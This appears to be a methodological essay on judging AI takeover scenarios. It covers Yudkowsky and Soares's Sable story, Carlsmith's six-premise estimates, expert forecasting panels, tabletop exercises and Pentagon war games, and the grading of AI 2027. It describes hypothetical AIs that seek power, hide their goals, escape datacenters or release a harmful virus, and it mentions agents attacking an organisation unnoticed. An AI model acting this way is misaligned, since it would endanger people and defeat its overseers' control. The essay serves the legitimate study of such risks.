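Yudkowsky avoids the multiplication. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that we can predict the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence without knowing the steps that would lead to it, much as Yudkowsky could predict that Kasparov would win at chess without predicting his moves.

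Yudkowsky and Soares tell a long story about an AI called Sable. According to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of their book, Sable tries many ways of gaining power and then releases a very contagious virus. It seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, and people turn to Sable for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that events would not follow this particular course. They use the story only to show that a mind cleverer than everyone else would have many ways to win, including some no human had thought of.

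They are right that extinction is more likely than the particular story of a virus that causes cancer. Extinction by some route must be at least as likely as extinction by that virus, just as Linda is at least as likely to be a bank teller as a feminist bank teller. A critic who refutes the virus story has ruled out only one route. But this comparison doesn't show how likely extinction is, because it could be more likely than the story and still be very unlikely.

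We can predict an outcome without predicting the path to it when something pushes toward that outcome on every path. On a roulette wheel with 37 pockets, 18 are red. If a gambler bets £1 on red 10,000 times, nobody can predict the sequence of wins and losses, but the expected loss is about £270 and the chance of finishing ahead is only about 1 in 300. We can calculate both figures because we know the casino's advantage on every spin. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the AI to have a similar advantage, even when people control the power stations and other AIs.

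They support it with two comparisons. A modern army would easily defeat one from the 1800s, and humans dominate the other animals. Soldiers in the 1800s were presumably as intelligent as soldiers now, so the first comparison shows the effect of better weapons and training. The second is about intelligence, but it faces the objections Ernest Davis raised against Bostrom.

The Argument's reviewer, who accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill us, prefers a comparison with parents. A five-year-old who tries to trap a parent in a room to eat ice cream will fail, because the child doesn't know what it would take to trap an adult. This illustrates well how hard it is to plan against someone who understands the world much better. But the parent also has the keys and the money, and weighs several times as much as the child. A better test of intelligence alone would start with the parent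 locked in the garage and the child holding the only phone.

The reviewer finds larger gaps elsewhere. The book argues openly that a superintelligence could destroy us, that it would almost certainly want something that did so as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The reviewer thinks it also relies on two premises that it hardly defends:

- Nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals of its own.
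- Waiting for more warning signs makes no sense, because we have already seen enough.

The reviewer is unsure about both, and expects AI companies to build systems that are superhuman in some respects but not in general. If so, the title could be true and everyone could still live, because nobody would build a generally superhuman system. The reviewer still thinks it outrageous that companies are trying to build one.

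None of these objections is about Sable. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares' claim that the details of the story do not matter to their argument. If so, readers should be about as confident after reading the story as after reading only the premises, but Carroll's experiments suggest that many will be more confident.

Mowshowitz found that people demand a detailed, realistic plan before they will believe an AI could win. When he gives them one, he has to leave out everything a superintelligence could do that humans cannot foresee, and he worries that readers then picture a film in which plucky humans might beat a machine. So a modest story could also make people underestimate the danger.

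### Possible, impossible or unknown

The philosopher of science Gregor Betz has proposed a way to use scenarios without giving them probabilities. He developed it mainly for climate policy, in works such as *What's the Worst Case?* (2010), because climate scientists could describe many possible futures but could not say how likely each one was. He treats a scenario as a claim that something is possible, which researchers should test against everything they know.

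Testing a scenario can have three results. If researchers show that the scenario is consistent with what they know, they have verified that it is possible. If they show that it contradicts something they know, they have ruled it out. Otherwise it remains an unsettled hypothesis. Betz warns against treating unsettled scenarios as impossible merely because nobody has shown that they could happen. He prefers that people invent scenarios freely and then try to rule them out.

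Here is how some claims from takeover stories might come out:

| Claim | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI persuades strangers to give away money | Verified | It happened in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment |
| AI agents attack another organisation before their developer realises | Verified | OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 |
| Copies of an AI on Earth and Mars answer each other within a second | Ruled out | Light takes at least three minutes to make the journey |
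| A virus seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers | Unsettled | Some viruses cause cancer, but nobody has shown that one could do this |
| One superintelligence stops all others from existing | Unsettled | Nobody has built one |

Verifying each step separately does not verify the whole story. An AI might be able to hide from everyone, and it might be able to employ a million people, but probably not both at once. Assuming that institutions won't react causes a similar problem, because a story in which Congress never reacts shows at most what could happen if Congress never reacted.

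This method is stricter than ordinary talk of plausibility. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* defines plausibility partly by how well people can picture a future, tell it as a story and accept it as a basis for action. Sable's virus may be highly plausible under that definition, even though it is unsettled under Betz's.

Officials can use Betz's categories to set aside whatever researchers have ruled out. But nearly all the important claims about superintelligence are unsettled, and the method does not rank them, so a takeover that everyone thinks fairly likely can fall in the same category as one that everyone thinks absurd.

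### Carlsmith's six premises

The most careful attempt to calculate the odds of a takeover dates from April 2021, when the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report is about whether AI systems might seek power and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith (2021) divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

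In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, to assess the same premises. Carlsmith reports their results in *Superforecasting the Premises in "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"* (2023).

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
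| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build such AI safely than to build a dangerous version that looks attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

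Carlsmith did not put much weight on his 5% estimate. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%.

He also knew about the multiple-stage fallacy. He rewrote the argument with three premises and got about the same answer (65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%). This is a weaker check than it looks, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He would also add a percentage point or two, because catastrophes could happen without all six premises being true.

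The superforecasters' estimates depended heavily on the method. When asked directly for the probability that all the premises were true, they gave a median of 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. Part of the gap may be statistical, since the product of the medians need not equal the median of people's overall estimates. But we would also expect such a gap if they had trouble imagining that the earlier premises were true.

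The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving them a combined probability of 42% to his 21%. The large disagreement is over the next two. In a world where dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones, Carlsmith put the chance that the systems would do enormous damage and go on to disempower humanity at 26% (0.65 × 0.4), while the superforecasters put it at about 1.25%. Most of the argument about the contest is over these two premises, because they cover whether human institutions stop the AI.

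Carlsmith's reasons for doubting them are mostly about institutions. He expected many smaller incidents to serve as warnings, and thought companies and governments would have strong incentives to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He also noted that a trillion dollars is about six times Hurricane Katrina's damage, which is far short of the loss of all human control. But he was pessimistic about international cooperation and expected the least careful developers to put pressure on the others. Soares, who reviewed the report, put the overall probability above 77%, partly because he expected people to respond incompetently to any warnings.

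The sixth premise is that it would be a catastrophe if AI permanently disempowered humanity. The superforecasters gave this a probability of 40%, and Carlsmith gave it 95%. It is a different kind of question from the other premises. Carlsmith regards it as substantially a matter of ethics, and a good record of forecasting elections does not obviously help with it.

### Panels of experts

Larger panels from the same period also disagreed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at about 1%, and the experts put it at about 6%. Both groups thought AI was the most likely cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* compares their answers with a 16% estimate by Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk.

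Supporters of the tournament hoped that people would persuade each other. But one participant, replying to Carlsmith's post on the superforecasters, wrote that there was hardly any arguing in their group and that most superforecasters had not engaged deeply with the arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024) reports that the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The first figure is about 170 times the second. Their ordinary average is about 10%, while their geometric mean, which Tversky and Kahneman used, is about 1.5%. A newspaper could report either average as the panel's view without making an arithmetical mistake.

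It is hard to decide which group to believe. Superforecasters have better records, but they earned them on questions settled within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting AI takeovers. The experts know more about the subject, but many chose it because they were already worried, as Carlsmith says of himself and his friends. For coups, forecasters can at least start from the 457 attempts on Powell and Thyne's list.

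All these estimates were made before 2025, so they don't represent current opinion. AI has improved a great deal since then, which is a reason to raise the probabilities that powerful systems are possible and that companies want to build them. But setting both to 100% in the table raises Carlsmith's original figure only from 5% to 10%, and the superforecasters' from 0.2% to 0.3%. Evidence about the fourth and fifth premises could change the results much more. The incidents of 2026 are the sort of warnings Carlsmith expected, and the 54 days OpenAI took to notice the Medicare breach are better evidence about those two premises than another record score on a mathematics test would be.

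## Role-played exercises and scored scenarios

Someone who writes a takeover story usually decides what the president, the generals and the AI do, so nothing in the story can surprise the writer. One remedy is to have other people play the institutions and see what they do. Another is to include dates and numbers that can be checked later against what happened.

### How a tabletop exercise runs

A **tabletop exercise** is a structured role-play in which people play the part of governments, firms or AI systems as a scenario unfolds. The organisers give each player or team a role, goals and perhaps private information. In each turn, the players negotiate and then say what they will do, openly or in a secret note to the umpire. The umpire decides the outcome, often with dice, and describes the new situation. A turn may represent a few days or a couple of years.

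Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox developed one of the best-known exercises about AI, *Intelligence Rising*. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large AI companies. They choose policies and put research effort into technologies on a chart, where each advance requires earlier ones. AI becomes more capable as the teams invest in it. Players have included officials, AI company staff and students.

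*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races between the teams made the world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements but then had trouble keeping them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change a game's course.

The AI Futures Project's exercises focus on the period when AI begins to automate AI research. One player acts for the AI systems, which may or may not be loyal to their developers. About 25 of these exercises informed the scenario in Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*. If a later exercise by the same organisers has a similar outcome, it is weak evidence for the scenario, because their beliefs about AI progress shaped both.

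RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) describes an exercise in which players acted as senior US national security officials after cyberattacks of uncertain origin. They had to consider that AI agents outside anyone's control may be responsible. Their choice of response depended heavily on whom they blamed. For example, a threat of retaliation might deter a foreign government but would do little to deter software with no territory.

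| Exercise | Players act for | How the AI's capability is set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Intelligence Rising* | Two governments and AI companies | Teams invest in research, with some luck |
| AI Futures Project | Governments, companies and the AI systems | Organisers rely largely on their own forecasts |
| RAND's *Robot Insurgency* | US national security officials | The scenario fixes it in advance |

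### What the players decide and what the umpire decides

Suppose that in every game one team tries to steal another's AI model, and the umpire rules that the theft succeeds on a roll of three or more on a six-sided die. Over 43 games, about 29 thefts will succeed. The organisers could accurately report that theft succeeded in two thirds of their games, but that rate would come from the umpire's rule. The players would have contributed the decision to attempt the theft in every game.

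The same distinction applies to the rest of the game. A player's decision to sign a treaty, hide an accident or ignore a warning is some evidence about how people behave under pressure, but the umpire's ruling that a virus spreads or an AI escapes remains a stipulation however many times the game is played.

Repeated games also provide less evidence than their number suggests because they share rules, facilitators and often a kind of player. Statisticians adjust for this with a formula. If n games have an average correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much information about an average as

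n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent games. With 43 games and a correlation of 0.2, that is 43/9.4, or between four and five. Nobody has measured the correlation for these exercises, so 0.2 is only an illustration, and even this adjustment does not correct an error that the umpire makes every time.

Organisers could learn more by running the exercise with the same players under two umpires, one sceptical about AI and one who expects a takeover. If the players signed the same treaty both times, that would be evidence about the players. An AI victory under only the second umpire would suggest that the umpire's expectations had shaped the result.

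### No human can play a superintelligence

The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run war games during the Cold War, remarked that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. This is a good reason to play a scenario against other people, who will think of moves that its author missed. It is also why nobody can play the role of a superintelligence. The player can announce that the AI has found a flaw in every bank's software, but cannot find the flaw, so the umpire must decide whether it exists.

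Organisers can imitate some of the AI's advantages. To represent numbers, speed and good espionage, they could give its role to a team of ten, allow the team an hour to think and each government five minutes, and show the team the other players' secret orders. But the team would still be limited to ideas that its members could come up with.

When human players act as the AI, a win is more informative than a loss. If they win with ordinary ideas and fair rulings, a real superintelligence with the same resources should be able to do at least as well. A loss doesn't show that a superintelligence would also lose, because it might find something the players missed.

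But players also portray the institutions poorly. A player who acts as the president for an afternoon has no intelligence agencies to consult and no staff to draft orders. No player risks prison for helping with a coup, and some may prefer an exciting game to a cautious one. These differences could favour either side, so even a win is hard to interpret.

### Two Pentagon war games

In September 1964 the Pentagon ran a war game called Sigma II to examine whether the United States could win in Vietnam by gradually increasing military pressure. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. In the game, bombing North Vietnam did not stop it from supporting the insurgents in the South, and the Americans were drawn deeper into the war. Six months later, the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam anyway.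 By the end of 1968 it had more than 500,000 troops in the South.

Some of the most powerful people in Washington had taken part in the game and received its warning. But anyone who dislikes a game's result can blame the umpire, who can't prove that a real enemy would have acted the same way. Officials who lose an exercise about AI could easily blame the umpire too.

Sigma II is famous partly because it was right. As with the conquistadors, we would also need to know about the failures, meaning any Pentagon games of those years that predicted wars or victories that never came.

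Millennium Challenge 2002 was a US military exercise that cost about $250 million and had some 13,500 participants. A retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the enemy forces. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, and attacked their fleet with missiles and swarms of small boats. He sank 16 simulated ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The organisers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. They also restricted what Van Riper could do, for instance by making him switch on air-defence radars where American forces could destroy them. He stopped commanding the enemy side in protest, and the Americans won.

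The organisers had a reasonable case for refloating the ships, because real troops and aircrews were waiting to practise the later stages and would have learned little from an exercise that ended at the start. But once the organisers had limited the enemy's choices, the American victory could no longer show that the plan would work against an enemy who chose freely.

Umpires in exercises about AI face the same temptation, and their rulings can favour either side. They may stop the AI from winning in the first hour so that players can discuss a treaty, or rule out an early shutdown so that players encounter a superintelligence. Either ruling is fine for teaching, provided the organisers report what would have happened without it.

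### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a written scenario, so no umpire can overrule events, and it contains enough dates and numbers to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) checks the scenario's first year. Its main measure is the pace of events relative to the scenario, where 1 means as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast.

In February 2026, the graders estimated that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and reaches superintelligence 32 months later, at the end of 2027. At 65% of the pace, the same progress would take about 49 months (32/0.65), until mid-2029. The graders expected superintelligence later still, in mid-2030, because they thought the growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

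There were 15 quantitative predictions, seven of them about computing power. The graders averaged within each category first so that computing power would not dominate, which gave results from 58% to 66%. When they averaged the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. At 84%, the scenario's superintelligence would arrive in mid-2028, about a year sooner than at 65%. The graders had a sensible reason to average by category, but someone who wanted an earlier date could also find a reason to use the individual predictions.

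Some items were hard to grade even with exact numbers. The graders found that progress on METR's measure of the length of coding task AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as a typical forecast from their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the different curve they had mistakenly published. The score for company valuations also depends on the day someone checks it, because valuations change mainly when investors buy new shares. The graders found that valuation was moving at 44% of the predicted pace, but a few months later a reply on the blog Second Thoughts put it about on trend.

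The overall scores have since risen:

| Date in 2026 | Compared with *AI 2027* | What the comparison uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | About 65% of the pace | 15 numerical predictions for 2025, averaged by category |
| July | "More like 75%" | A note added to the February grading |
| August | 70–90% of the pace | A revised set of measures |
| November | 5 months ahead | How much AI speeds up AI progress |

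These figures are not all based on the same predictions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions from the August score. One of the benchmark predictions had been among the scenario's worst misses, so the score would probably have risen even if AI progress had not sped up.

The November comparison uses only one measure. METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that these figures would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Three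 months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

That is a large change to base on an estimate that few people can check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate also relied on well-specified tests, which leave out much of what researchers do.

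Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such tests make AI look far more capable than it is at real work. He points to OpenAI's data on tasks inside the company, which show that the length of research task its AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* projected. So by the end of the year, progress was behind the scenario's projections when measured by OpenAI's ordinary work, but ahead of them when measured by Anthropic's test scores.

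Its authors also did most of the grading. To their credit, they have published their misses, but they chose the measures and the weights. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential forecasting models and compare their predictions with what happens. They note that the field still has few resolved forecasts to show how far it can be trusted.

### Predictions about governments and the public

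Most of the graded predictions concern technology and money. In February, the graders discussed quantitative results for benchmarks, task lengths, finances, computing power and the speed-up of research. By August, they could also score some of the scenario's predictions about governments and the public.

| Type | *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 85% on a leading coding benchmark by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
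| Money | $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| Money | A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Competition | Rivals 3–9 months behind the leader | American rivals 0–2 months behind |
| Government | China brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August |
| Public | Growing concern about AI in a particular survey | No increase in that survey by August |

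Only two items in the August grading were about how a government or the public would respond, and both were misses. Lifland and colleagues call public concern their biggest numerical error, but suspect they chose a poor survey, because AI seems much more prominent in public life than a year earlier. Two items are too few to show that the authors are bad at predicting institutions, or that a good record on computing power and revenue carries over to politics.

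The most important political predictions are not yet due. In the scenario, the Oversight Committee votes in late 2027, and Agent-5 wins over officials after that. Even if every prediction about data centres proves correct, the predictions about the committee could still be wrong.

A reader of the February grading raised a similar problem about AI's goals. People can score a benchmark as soon as a company releases a model, but checking whether the model is aligned is much harder before something goes seriously wrong. The takeover in *AI 2027* depends on hidden goals, so the usual scores do not test its central assumption either.

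The scenario's critics have a mixed record so far. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives only its author's views, doubted that China would suddenly "wake up" to AI in mid-2026, and this looks right. The author also expected AI agents to start trying to escape their datacenters in 2027, and only alignment researchers to care. The incidents of 2026 came sooner than that, and governments responded.

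The same author explained in advance why events would probably seem slow compared with the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, and the critic thinks that choosing the most plausible next step each time leaves out surprises such as wars, scandals and sudden regulation. Suppose there are twenty possible disruptions, each with an independent 5% chance. Any particular one probably won't happen, so a story that includes it is probably wrong, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The most likely single story can therefore have fewer disruptions than most real futures. This is a reasonable defence of a scenario when events lag behind it, but people could use it to excuse almost any delay.

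Since August, Lifland and colleagues have conditioned their forecasts on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This makes it clear that they assume no institutional response, but it also means that the arrival date will not test the forecast if a government slows AI down.

### Older scenarios and forecasts

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described each year up to 2026. It anticipated the spread of chatbots, training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on AI chip exports. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. The blog's author also worked on *AI 2027*, so he is not an independent judge.

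He predicted at least one technical advance too late. He expected AI to reach expert level at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero already played as well as the better human players on an online site in 2022. His larger misses concern society. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories, but an *AI 2027* co-author has since acknowledged, in a remark quoted by Second Thoughts, that such propaganda has been less effective than feared. He did correctly predict a government decision, the export controls.

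His good record helps explain why people took *AI 2027* seriously, but it was also one reason they noticed him among the many who wrote about the future of AI in 2021. It is stronger evidence about his next scenario, because readers could pick that one out before they knew how it would turn out.

Unlike *AI 2027*, which overestimated the pace of AI progress, other forecasters have mostly underestimated it. Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as events they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

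But the direction of the error depends on the question. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, respondents expected AI to score 88% on the coding benchmark by the end of 2025, and it scored 81%. But they expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Raising every forecast on the assumption that people always underestimate AI would have made the coding forecast less accurate.

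All of these forecasts looked only a few years ahead. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?* (2002) reviewed a longer-range forecast, a 1967 list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener each considered very likely before the end of the century. A panel of experts judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

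Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in those fields, such as the falling cost of computing. That is encouraging for forecasts of computing power, which has also followed fairly regular trends in recent years. It gives less support to forecasts of what a legislature will do, because nobody has a comparable trend to project from.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for broader lessons but found little good evidence. Many old forecasts were too vague to score, and few included probabilities. A forecast that something "could" happen can hardly be wrong, whereas someone who calls 100 innovations "very likely" has clearly been overconfident if fewer than half of them happen.

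### A recommended scenario

The AI Futures Project published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026, in which governments act. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as "a wish list" and not a prediction. The United States makes only good decisions, by stipulation. Everyone else has to behave believably, and other governments may try to thwart the Americans when it is in their interest.

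In this scenario, the United States and China agree to keep nearly all AI chips in datacenters that both countries can inspect. The scenario includes an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country training a military AI on the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the mid-2030s, the two governments pause AI development when AI is about as capable as the best humans. They use this AI under guard to work on alignment, and hand some powers to AI, including control of nuclear weapons, only when they are very confident that it is aligned.

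The stated goal of *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, so it would be wrong if its events did not happen. *Plan A* is a recommendation, so it would not be wrong for that reason. If no American president ever proposes the agreement, nobody can judge the accuracy of details such as the payment of $25,000 to every citizen in 2033. The plan fails as a recommendation if governments could not carry it out, or if they did and it went badly.

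Sarma and colleagues point out that officials learn little from a forecast that an event has a 20% chance about whether a particular action would change that chance. A recommended scenario such as *Plan A* can help because it at least names the actions. But it also assumes what many people would doubt most, that the American government will make the right decision for more than a decade. Anyone using the story to estimate humanity's chances would have to include the possibility that the government won't.

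Other parts of the plan can be tested now. Engineers can try to build the monitoring equipment, which should take one or two years according to the plan. Auditors can try to trace a sample of chips from the factory to their present owners, ideally including some that a rival team has hidden. The plan's claim that China would accept the deal is well suited to a tabletop exercise in which people who know the Chinese government play its side and are free to refuse.
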